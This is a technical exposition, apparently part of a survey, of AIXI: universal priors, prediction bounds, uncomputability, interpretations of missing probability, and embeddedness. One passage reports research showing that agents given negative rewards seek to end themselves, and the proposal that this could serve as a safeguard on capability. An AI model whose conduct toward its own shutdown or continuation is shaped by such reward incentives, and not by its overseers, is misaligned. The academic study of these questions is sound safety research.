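Bellman and Kalaba assumed that the decision-maker can observe the physical state and, to keep their equations manageable, that only certain parameters are unknown. AIXI makes neither assumption. Its hypotheses are complete environments, which may depend on everything since the first cycle and need not share any states. The agent's belief is an infinite list of posterior weights, and in general no fixed set of counts can replace it. AIXI therefore uses the Bayesian decision rule without the simplifications that make it usable in small problems.

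The agent may also not know what it is supposed to achieve. Bellman and Kalaba mention this difficulty alongside unknown effects, an unknown duration and an incomplete list of possible decisions. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter deals with an unknown loss function by making the loss part of each percept. Each environment then predicts losses as well as observations, and the agent learns what is good for it the same way it learns everything else. The set of actions and the lifetime remain outside the mixture, so the designer must still fix them.

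Hutter criticises existing learning algorithms for handling exploration badly and proposes AIXI as a universal and optimal solution. The way AIXI explores is not new. Duff and Barto wrote that, for anyone willing to take a Bayesian view, Bellman and Kalaba had already resolved the conflict between exploring and exploiting in principle. Every Bayes-optimal agent makes this trade-off, and how much it explores depends on its prior. With nine rounds left, an agent that gives state G a weight of 0.05 never tries the risky lever, even if the lever would give a reward every time. AIXI contributes a specific prior over a very large class of environments, and whether it explores enough depends on that prior as much as on the decision rule.

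## Choosing the prior over all computable environments

The axioms of rational preference do not determine the prior. In some fields, symmetry helps to choose one. A physicist, for example, may give every arrangement of molecules the same probability because nothing distinguishes them. Hutter grants that this often works in statistical physics, but argues that only Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, is general enough to supply a prior in every situation. AIXI applies Occam's razor to a very large class of environments by giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

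### Environments that a program can approximate from below

AIXI's class contains every chronological environment whose percept probabilities are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate them from below. Given some actions and percepts, the program prints fractions that never decrease and that converge to $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and so on. Each fraction is a lower bound on the probability, but in general there is no way to tell how much further they will rise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and this standard term.

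The class includes semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. If the probabilities always add up to 1, the environment is a measure, and approximating them from below is enough to compute them to any precision. Suppose the reward is either 0 or 1, and the estimates have reached 0.39 for a reward of 0 and 0.59 for a reward of 1. The probability of a reward of 0 must then lie between 0.39 and 0.41, and a program can wait until this range is as narrow as required. With a semimeasure, the range may never become that narrow, because the estimates may never approach a total of 1.

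A program can list the whole class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions, by listing all monotone Turing machines, which can add to their output but never change what they have written. Each machine reads the agent's actions and an endless supply of random bits, and outputs percepts. One can approximate the probability of a given sequence of percepts from below by running the machine on more and more strings of bits for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the strings that have produced those percepts so far. By a theorem that Meulemans and colleagues cite, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine in this way.

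No program can pick out the measures from this list, because it would have to decide which machines keep producing output forever. Nor can a program list the measures any other way. Suppose a program could list all computable measures over sequences of zeros and ones. It could then compute their mixture with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and use it to construct a sequence in which each new symbol has a probability of at most 0.6 under the mixture. This sequence is computable, so the measure that predicts it with certainty must be in the list. If that measure is in tenth place, the mixture gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-10}$. But the first 14 symbols have a probability of at most $0.6^{14}$, which is less than $2^{-10}$. The same contradiction arises for any other place in the list, so no program can produce such a list.

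### Two ways to build the universal mixture

One construction gives each environment in the list a weight. Choose a universal machine $U$, and let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print the number of $\nu$ in the list. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$. The mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

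Each program must mark its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. If coin flips supply the bits, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-10}$. At most one program can come up, so the weights add up to at most 1.

No prior can give all computable environments the same positive weight, because the weights would have an infinite sum. Under any prior, at most 1,024 environments can have a weight of $2^{-10}$ or more. The environments with more weight need not be the simple ones.

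The other construction, which appears in AIXI's one-line formula, uses random programs:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that $U$ needs to produce the percepts. The sum equals the probability that $U$ responds to the actions with these percepts when coin flips determine each bit of its program.

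A sum over programs is also a weighted sum over environments, because the beginning of a program selects a machine and the rest supplies its random bits. For example, suppose ten bits at the start of a program make $U$ output the bits that follow as rewards. Producing $t$ particular rewards then takes a program of $10+t$ bits, which has weight $2^{-10}\cdot 2^{-t}$. An environment that tosses a fair coin for each reward would contribute the same amount if its weight in the list were $2^{-10}$.

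In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the two constructions equivalent but not necessarily equal. Each mixture belongs to the class, so each has a positive weight in the other. Their probabilities for the same percepts therefore differ by at most a constant factor, which may be large.

### How evidence outweighs simplicity

Suppose a 10-bit program describes a lever that gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability, and a 13-bit program describes a lever that repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0. The prior odds are $2^{-10}:2^{-13}$, or 8 to 1 in favour of the random lever. The agent pulls four times and gets 1, 1, 0, 1. These rewards have probability 1/16 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one, so the odds become $8 \times 1/16$ to 1, or 1 to 2.

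| Pulls so far, all fitting the pattern | Odds, random to pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 : 1 |
| 3 | 1 : 1 |
| 4 | 1 : 2 |
| 10 | 1 : 128 |

If these are the only two hypotheses, the agent now assigns probability $\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac56$ to another 1. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, so the data must be twice as likely under the longer program to make up for it.

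Positive weights also avoid a problem with some standard priors. If an agent considers every success probability of a lever from 0 to 1 equally likely, the hypothesis that the lever always succeeds has probability zero, and no number of successes can raise it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) discusses the same problem for the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose instead that the agent gives "always succeeds" a weight of 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 evenly as before. After $n$ straight successes, the odds for "always succeeds" are 0.01 to $0.99/(n+1)$, which are even at $n = 98$. The universal prior gives "always succeeds" some positive weight because a program can describe it.

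Hutter also mentions the difficulty of adding a new theory after the evidence is known. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein proposed general relativity, and it is unclear what prior his theory should have received. AIXI's class includes every computable theory from the start, so this question doesn't arise.

### What dominance guarantees

Every term in the mixture is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

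$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\ge w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

This property, called dominance, limits how many mistakes the mixture can make. Suppose the true environment is deterministic with weight $2^{-13}$, and a predictor always names the percept that $\xi$ considers most likely. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the percept that occurred had a probability of at most ½, so $\xi$'s probability for the whole sequence of percepts falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below $2^{-13}$, so the predictor makes at most 13 mistakes, however long it runs.

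For random environments, Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a bound on the total squared error. With actions included, it reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}^\pi_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{e_t}\bigl(\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}=K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $\mu$ is a measure. The proof compares $\mu$ and $\xi$ by the expected logarithm of their ratio. In each cycle the squared error is no larger than this quantity. Over all cycles the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole history, and by dominance that ratio is at most $1/w(\mu)$. For an environment with a complexity of 10 bits the bound is about 6.9, so the expected number of cycles in which the probability of a given percept is off by more than 0.1 is at most 693.

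The class need not contain the true environment. If it contains one close enough that the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true environment's probabilities to its own never exceeds $c$, the bound increases by only $c$.

Hutter's proof is for prediction without actions. In his 2003 survey, he argues that it also holds when there are actions, because they are "pure spectators" in the proof. Meulemans and colleagues use a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins to state a stronger result, that for any fixed policy, the mixture's probabilities for the entire future converge to the true ones with probability 1. AIXI therefore learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring.

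These results concern only the actions the agent takes. An agent that always pulls the safe lever can predict every reward it receives perfectly while badly underrating the risky lever, and the sum does not include this error. The bound also guarantees little about an action the agent takes only five times, since it allows 693 bad predictions and all five could be among them.

The bound is also weak for complex environments. If the shortest description of the environment takes a million bits, the total squared error may be as high as 693,000, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for an agent that lives for fewer than 693,000 time steps.

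### How much of the prior is a matter of choice

Hutter called AIXI "parameter-free" in his 2003 survey, but also said that it depends "(slightly)" on the choice of universal machine. In 2009 he wrote that AIXI is essentially unique only if it is essentially independent of the machine, the horizon, and the sets of actions and observations. He expected this independence to hold, but nobody had proved it. He considered finding a "natural" universal machine the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

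Simplicity depends on the language, as with the codes for the apple, the orange and the carrot. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example is the word "grue", which means green until a certain date and blue afterwards. In a language that has "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) as basic words, "all emeralds are grue" is simpler than "all emeralds are green". Universal machines can likewise differ in which hypotheses are simpler.

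The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine affects description lengths. One universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of some fixed length $c$, so $K$ on the first machine exceeds $K$ on the second by at most $c$ bits. For deterministic sequences, changing the machine therefore raises the bound on prediction errors by at most $c$.

A few bits of program length can have a permanent effect on an agent that acts. Suppose that state B of the two-lever world has a program of 10 bits and state G one of 12 bits, and ignore all other environments. State G then has a weight of 1/5, and an agent with nine rounds left tries the risky lever. If G's program instead takes 14 bits on another machine, its weight falls to 1/17, below the threshold of 1/10, so the agent pulls the safe lever nine times and never gets evidence against its prior. For a predictor,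 the same change would only raise the limit on errors by two.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem and call AIXI a relative theory. They also construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly.

For a subjectivist, a prior represents the agent's own degrees of belief, and any coherent prior is permissible. Hutter considers this subjective meaning of probability the most relevant one in AI, but he also wants a rule for choosing the initial beliefs. To a subjectivist, AIXI's prior is one of many permissible priors, and it represents the beliefs of an agent that expects a simple world and measures simplicity with a particular machine.

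Universality alone hardly restricts the choice of prior, because a universal prior only has to give some positive weight to every environment in the class. Leike and Hutter show that mixing any environment $\rho$ from the class into a universal mixture produces another universal mixture. For example, $0.01\,\xi+0.99\,\rho$ is universal, although it puts almost all its weight on $\rho$. Universality does exclude some coherent agents, such as the one that gives state G a probability of zero.

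Hutter has a further argument for the specific weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Suppose a short program can approximate some other weights $v(\nu)$ from below. This program and a code based on $v$ together describe any environment $\nu$, so $K(\nu)$ exceeds $\log_2(1/v(\nu))$ by at most a constant. The prediction bounds with universal weights are therefore nearly as good as with any such alternative, in every environment. Hutter calls this "more of a bootstrap argument", because it uses Occam's razor to restrict the alternatives to weights with short programs. The argument also concerns only prediction bounds, which don't determine how well an agent acts.

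The subjectivist view of where the prior comes from seems right, since somebody has to choose the machine. But it is little help to the designer of an artificial agent, because the agent has no beliefs to report until the designer supplies them. Hutter's prior at least rules out no computable environment, and a designer can state it without knowing anything about the agent's future surroundings.

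### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then simulate AIXI and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI's actions match the simulation, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first deviation on. This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight $w>0$.

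In the trap, AIXI never deviates and always gets reward 0. Because it learns to predict the results of its own policy, the value it expects from that policy (on a scale from 0 to 1) eventually falls below $w$. But the trap gave every percept probability 1, so its posterior weight is still at least $w$. Since any deviation would earn the full reward in the trap, deviating has an expected value of at least $w$. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

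The next best option is limit computability, in which a program's answers converge but nobody can tell how close they are to the limit. A program could run the first thousand candidate programs for a thousand steps each, calculate the best action from their outputs, then repeat this with a million programs and a million steps, and so on. One can stop it at any time and use its latest answer. But a short program that has produced no output for a billion steps may still produce output that fits the history, and its large weight could change the answer.

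The mixture $\xi$ can be approximated from below, but its predictions are only limit-computable. A prediction is a ratio of two probabilities, and as the estimates of these probabilities rise, the ratio can rise or fall. For example, it might fall from $0.10/0.20=0.5$ to $0.10/0.25=0.4$ and then rise to $0.14/0.25=0.56$.

Hutter wrote in 2009 that AIXI's actions are limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that this needs qualification, because exact ties cause trouble here as they do in a known environment. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids the problem: it can keep its current choice until another looks better by more than a set amount, and it will eventually stop switching. The table summarises their positive results:

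| | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best | Exactly the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ in a known computable environment | Computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI | Limit-computable | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells a program whether any given program ever stops. For an agent that lives forever, the entries for AIXI assume that value includes every reward the agent receives. Hutter's original definition counts only rewards in histories that never end, and under it, with some universal machines, even the near-best version of AIXI cannot be computed in the limit. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, because an ordinary program cannot approximate anything beyond it. The margin by which the near-best version falls short of the best can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older.

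*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the same analysis to prediction. Solomonoff's prior remains limit-computable if one rescales its predictions to add up to 1. If one instead removes all programs that eventually stop producing output, the result is no longer limit-computable for some universal machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the results to agents that seek information instead of reward, and finds that with a finite horizon they also have limit-computable near-best policies.

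Because AIXI is uncomputable, its hypothesis class leaves out some environments of interest, such as those containing another AIXI agent, which are not lower semicomputable. When two AIXI agents play a game, neither has the true environment among its hypotheses, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. This is known as the grain of truth problem, and in 2009 Hutter thought that a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel prize or Turing award.

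Meulemans and colleagues describe a solution from 2016 that uses reflective oracles. Such an oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can consult the same oracle, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. The class of environments that these machines can produce includes environments with other agents that are Bayes-optimal for that same class. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

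## Handling hypotheses that stop making predictions

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture print only finitely many percepts. For instance, a program might print ten percepts and then search for a number with a certain property before printing the eleventh. If no such number exists, the search never ends. Such programs make the mixture a semimeasure, which means its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. But expected utility is an average over complete outcomes, and a hypothesis that stops after ten percepts doesn't specify the rest of the outcome. The definition of AIXI therefore needs a rule for assigning utility to the unspecified part.

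### The missing probability

Suppose one cycle remains and three programs fit the history so far. The first has a posterior weight of 0.5 and predicts a reward of 2. The second has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a reward of 1. The third has a weight of 0.2 and prints nothing. The mixture then gives probability 0.5 to a reward of 2 and 0.3 to a reward of 1, and the other 0.2 is missing. In general, the missing probability after a history and an action is

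$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If a percept does arrive, the third program's weight falls to zero because it did not predict that percept. If the other two programs both fit the new percept's observation and differed only in later rewards, Bayes' rule rescales their weights to 0.625 and 0.375. So the agent never observes the missing probability, which matters only beforehand, when the agent compares actions.

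Suppose the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the agent assigns an action probability 0.5 of a reward of 2 and 0.3 of a reward of 1. The missing 0.2 belongs to a program that stops producing output before it specifies a reward. The agent could count the missing reward as 0, which makes the action worth $0.5\cdot 2+0.3\cdot 1=1.3$. It could ignore that program and divide by the remaining 0.8, which gives $1.3/0.8=1.625$. Or it could assume the lowest possible reward, which gives $1.3+0.2\cdot 1=1.5$. If another action has an expected reward of 1.4 with no probability missing, the agent should choose it under the first method but not under the other two.

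### Stopped histories as outcomes

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter use a "perilous" environment to illustrate the problem. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction ends with probability ½ before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights sum to 1 over all cycles.

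An agent that always chooses action 2 receives at least $n$ rewards with probability $2^{-n}$. It therefore receives exactly $n$ rewards with probability $2^{-n}-2^{-(n+1)}=2^{-(n+1)}$, which is ½ for no rewards, ¼ for one and ⅛ for two. These probabilities add up to 1, so no probability is missing once we count histories that stop as outcomes.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this always works. Let $\nu^\pi(h)$ be the probability that the history begins with $h$ when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$, and let $P(h)$ be the probability that it stops exactly there:

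$$P(h)=\nu^\pi(h)-\sum_{a,e}\nu^\pi(hae)$$

There is exactly one ordinary probability measure $P$ on finite and infinite histories for which each $\nu^\pi(h)$ is the total probability of $h$ and all its finite and infinite continuations. The proof is a routine use of Carathéodory's extension theorem, which builds a full probability measure from the probabilities of simple events.

With $P$, the agent can maximise an ordinary expected utility if its utility function also assigns values to finite histories and meets the continuity condition that guarantees an optimal policy exists. The theorem does not determine those values.

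### Death as the end of the percepts

The usual choice is to value a finite history as the discounted sum of the rewards the agent received before the history ended. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defends a literal reading of this choice, in which the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. A policy responds to histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent can never act again.

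The same agent can also be described without any missing probability. The environment gets an extra "death" percept, which receives the missing probability and, once it occurs, repeats forever with a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 per cycle, although nobody set that number explicitly.

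In the perilous environment, always choosing action 1 is worth 1. For action 2, the reward in cycle $t$ has size 2 and weight $2^{-t}$, and it arrives with probability $2^{-t}$, so the value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

In any single cycle, action 2 also has an expected reward of $½\cdot 2=1$. It is worse only because it puts later rewards at risk.

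Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the missing probability represents anything like the end of the world. Solomonoff's framework is supposed to be universal because one can encode any prediction problem as a sequence of symbols, so one should be able to encode the possibility that the world ends too. Sterkenburg sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, because they allow a class of hypotheses to contain its own universal mixture. This seems right about most programs that stop making predictions. A program stuck searching for a number doesn't describe the agent's death, and a program that does could go on printing blank percepts afterwards.

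### Two definitions of value

The calculation above counts each reward with the probability that it arrives. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime does something else. Write $d_t$ for the weight of a reward in cycle $t$, and let the actions follow the policy $\pi$. The two definitions, from the start of the agent's life, are

$$\text{recursive:}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:t}}d_t\,r_t\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

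$$\text{iterative:}\quad \lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}(d_1r_1+\cdots+d_mr_m)\;\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The first definition of value is called recursive because it also follows from working backwards one cycle at a time. In the second, a reward counts only if the history lasts until cycle $m$, or, in the limit, only if it lasts forever. The two definitions agree when the percept probabilities in every cycle add up to 1, the condition that allowed the expectimax recursion to be written as one long formula, but they disagree for AIXI.

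Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the iterative definition leads to a bad choice. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment then continues forever without further rewards. The first action has an iterative value of 0 because its history ends, so the agent chooses the smaller reward. In the perilous environment, the iterative value of always choosing action 2 is 0 instead of ⅔, because the agent survives forever with probability zero.

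In terms of Wyeth and Hutter's measure $P$, the recursive definition counts the rewards in a history that stops, while the iterative definition counts none of them. AIXI's one-line formula has the iterative form with a fixed $m$. A program that outputs high rewards for every cycle except the last and then stops is left out of the sum, so its rewards are not counted.

Leike and Hutter adopt the recursive definition mainly because it makes AIXI easier to approximate. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the recursive sum, whereas the iterative sum can rise as new rewards come in and fall as more histories end.

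### What happens when rewards are negative

Adding the same constant to all utilities never changes which act is best, but adding a constant to all rewards can do so if some histories stop, because a dead agent's reward remains 0.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes action 1 pay −2 and action 2 pay −1. Always choosing action 1 is then worth −2. An agent that always chooses action 2 can expect to live through only a third of the total weight, since $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac13$, so its value falls by only 1, from ⅔ to −⅓. Action 2 becomes the better choice, partly because it will soon end the agent's life. Subtracting any amount above ½ reverses the choice.

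Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIμ, leaving aside situations in which every action is worth 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end the interaction at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

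They suggest that a designer might use this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to terminate itself as soon as it became capable enough, so nobody would need to specify or enforce a limit on its abilities. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way and that giving it a safe means of ending itself is a hard design problem. The idea also depends on interpreting the end of predictions as death with zero reward. If the agent's model includes an explicit death state, the designer chooses the reward for that state, so the zero is a mathematical convention rather than a fact about agents' preferences.

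### Survival as evidence of safety

AIμ knows how dangerous its environment is, but AIXI has to learn this from experience, which can never include its own death. Suppose an agent compares the perilous environment with a safe one that gives the same rewards and never ends. It starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the perilous one. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds halve, because survival has probability ½ in the perilous environment and 1 in the safe one. After ten survivals the odds are 1,000 to 1,024, or about even. If the environment is perilous, only one agent in 1,024 survives that long, but its survival badly misleads it about the danger.

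Martin and colleagues show that this is typical. For any risky computable environment, the weight of the true environment relative to its safe counterpart never rises while the agent lives. As AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it goes to zero. They attribute this to an observation selection effect, since the agent sees only histories in which it is still alive. The updating is sound, because survival is evidence of safety. The limit matters less than it may seem, because an agent that faces a fixed risk in every cycle will almost certainly die first.

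AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence about what jumping would do.

### Renormalising the predictions

Solomonoff removed the missing probability by dividing each prediction by the total of all the predictions for that cycle:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

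In the example with three programs, rescaling changes 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3. The rescaled probabilities for a whole sequence are never lower than the original ones. Leike and Hutter point out that the universal mixture therefore keeps its dominance and predicts just as well.

Another way to rescale is to remove every program that will ever stop. If the program that predicts a reward of 2 will stop one cycle later, this method removes it too, and the reward of 1 gets probability 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider Solomonoff's method the most attractive, philosophically and technically, though they grant that it isn't unique.

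They also found a case in which normalisation affects prediction. In this case, every second symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones repeats the one before it, while the others are arbitrary and need not follow any computable rule. The normalised mixture's probability for the correct repetition converges to 1, but the unnormalised mixture's can fail to, because on some of these sequences the probabilities it gives to zero and one keep summing to substantially less than 1.

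A procedure that builds a string one symbol at a time shows how so much probability can go missing. Given a number $n$, it repeatedly searches for a next symbol that would give the extended string a probability above $2^{-n}$, and appends the other symbol instead. Each step discards more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the string eventually stops growing. Its two continuations then have a combined probability of at most $2\cdot 2^{-n}$. But a program needs only $n$ to carry out the procedure, and a code for $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so the string itself has a probability of at least $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor. For $n=20$ that is 1/400, compared with about 1/524,000 for the continuations. Most of the difference comes from programs like the one that carries out this procedure, which prints the string and then searches forever for the next symbol.

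An agent that renormalises ignores any chance that the interaction will end. In the perilous environment, action 2 then appears to give a certain reward of 2 in every cycle, so its value is 2, compared with 1 for action 1. Renormalising is reasonable if the missing probability is only a defect of the predictor. If the interaction really ends half the time, the agent ignores a risk that is crucial to its choice.

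Sterkenburg also objects that a program can approximate the original mixture from below but not the normalised one, which is only limit-computable. He therefore asks why one should not use an ordinary mixture of all limit-computable measures instead.

### A set of distributions and its worst case

Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance. A program that stops makes no prediction about what comes next, so any continuation is possible. The belief then corresponds to a set of probability distributions, which they call its core. The core contains every distribution $p$ with $p(A)\ge\nu(A)$ for every event $A$. In the example with three programs, the probability of a reward of 2 can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how much of the missing 0.2 is assigned to it.

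A cautious agent can value each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives this minimum without a search through the set. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

For each utility level $b$, the $\nu$-value of the set of infinite histories with utility at least $b$ is the probability $P$ of those histories plus the probability of every stopped history whose continuations all reach $b$. A stopped history that might still fall short of $b$ adds nothing. Integrating these $\nu$-values over all levels gives the generalised expected utility, which equals the ordinary expected utility if no probability is missing.

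In the example with three programs and possible rewards of 1 and 2, the agent is certain to get at least 1, whatever fills the gap. The levels from 0 to 1 therefore contribute $1\cdot 1$. Only the first program guarantees more than 1, so the levels from 1 to 2 contribute $1\cdot 0.5$. The total is 1.5, as before.

For an agent that always chooses action 2 in the perilous environment, the possible rewards are again 1 and 2. A missing reward therefore counts as 1, and the discounted total can't be less than 1. Each reward of 2 that arrives raises this guaranteed minimum, first to 1.5, then to 1.75, and so on:

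| Levels of the total | What guarantees them | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Nothing further | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | One reward of 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | Two rewards of 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 1.75 to 1.875 | Three rewards of 2 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The contributions add up to $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac43$. Summing over cycles gives the same value, since in cycle $t$ the agent receives 2 with probability $2^{-t}$ and counts 1 otherwise, which gives $\sum_t 2^{-t}(1+2^{-t})=1+\tfrac13$. Action 1 has no missing probability and is worth 1. The worst-case agent therefore chooses action 2, while an agent that treats the missing probability as death chooses action 1.

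The pessimist takes the risk because its worst case is a continued life with the lowest possible reward, which is better than the zeros that the death reading assigns.

### When the worst case equals the standard value

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative numbers and includes 0. The Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum then equals the recursive value. Their proof uses a lemma that turns the integral into an ordinary expectation under $P$, in which each stopped history has the utility of its worst continuation. Because 0 is the lowest reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so the total is what the agent had already received, just as if it had died.

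The three readings respond differently when the designer adds a constant to all rewards. Each cell shows the value of always choosing action 1, then of always choosing action 2:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death | Renormalised | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **1**, 2/3 | 1, **2** | 1, **4/3** |
| 0 and 1 | 0, **1/3** | 0, **1** | 0, **1/3** |
| −2 and −1 | −2, **−1/3** | −2, **−1** | −2, **−5/3** |

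The middle row satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the death and worst-case readings give the same values there. The choice of policy changes from row to row only under the death reading. Under the worst-case reading, the value of a missing reward shifts with the other rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards changes every policy's value by the same amount.

However, the worst-case reading is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list contains 0, 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0, even though the perilous environment never does. The value of action 2 then falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent goes back to action 1.

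Much of the literature on AIXI assumes rewards from 0 to 1, in which case death is equivalent to the worst case as long as 0 is a possible reward. Leike and Hutter, who make that assumption, remark that the interpretation of semimeasures doesn't matter, which is fair for their own theorems but not for negative rewards or general utility functions.

### Reasons for and against pessimism

One technical advantage of the worst-case reading is that an optimal policy remains optimal as the history unfolds, except with probability zero. Worst-case rules can lead an agent to abandon its plans, but this one doesn't, because the lemma turns it into an ordinary expectation with a separate term for each history.

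The other advantage is computational. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the best worst-case value at the start of the agent's life from below. The death reading doesn't guarantee this. With rewards of 0 and below, for example, a program can typically approximate the standard value only from above. Wyeth and Hutter caution that their result doesn't make near-optimal versions of AIXI easier to compute, since those need only limit computability. The result can help show that the bounded version AIXI*tl* converges, depending on the strength of the proof system it uses.

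Neither advantage is a reason to expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An optimist with the same set of distributions could count every missing reward in the perilous environment as 2, and so value action 2 at 2 instead of 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking instead for a philosophically justified way to normalise, following Solomonoff.

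## Deciding whether the agent's own actions count as evidence

AIXI's belief is a mixture that assigns probabilities to percepts but treats the agent's actions as inputs. A belief can instead assign a probability to every complete history, including the actions, and predict the next percept by conditioning on what the agent has just done. An action can then be evidence about the world as well as a way of affecting it.

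Suppose one pull of the two levers remains and state G has probability 0.4. Whoever set the risky lever had studied the agent's program, and as a result agents like this one pull the risky lever 75% of the time in state G and 25% of the time in state B. If the pull is an input, the risky lever is worth 0.4 and the agent should take the sure 0.5. If the agent conditions on its pull, it gets

$$P(\text{G}\mid\text{risky})=\frac{0.4\cdot 0.75}{0.4\cdot 0.75+0.6\cdot 0.25}=\frac23$$

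and the risky lever is the better choice. Conditioning on a safe pull lowers the probability of G to about 0.18, although the safe lever pays the same in both states. AIXI's posterior weights, by contrast, never change because of an action alone.

Treating actions as inputs puts the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. Nothing in the game can rewrite the player's policy. This separation is accurate for a chess program but less so for a robot that must inspect and repair itself, or for a program that deals with copies of itself.

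### Newcomb's problem

Everitt and colleagues model an agent inside its environment using a hidden state $s$ that influences both the action $a$ and the percept $e$. The probability that all three occur together is the product of $P(s)$ for the state, $P(a\mid s)$ for the action given that state, and $P(e\mid s,a)$ for the percept given both.

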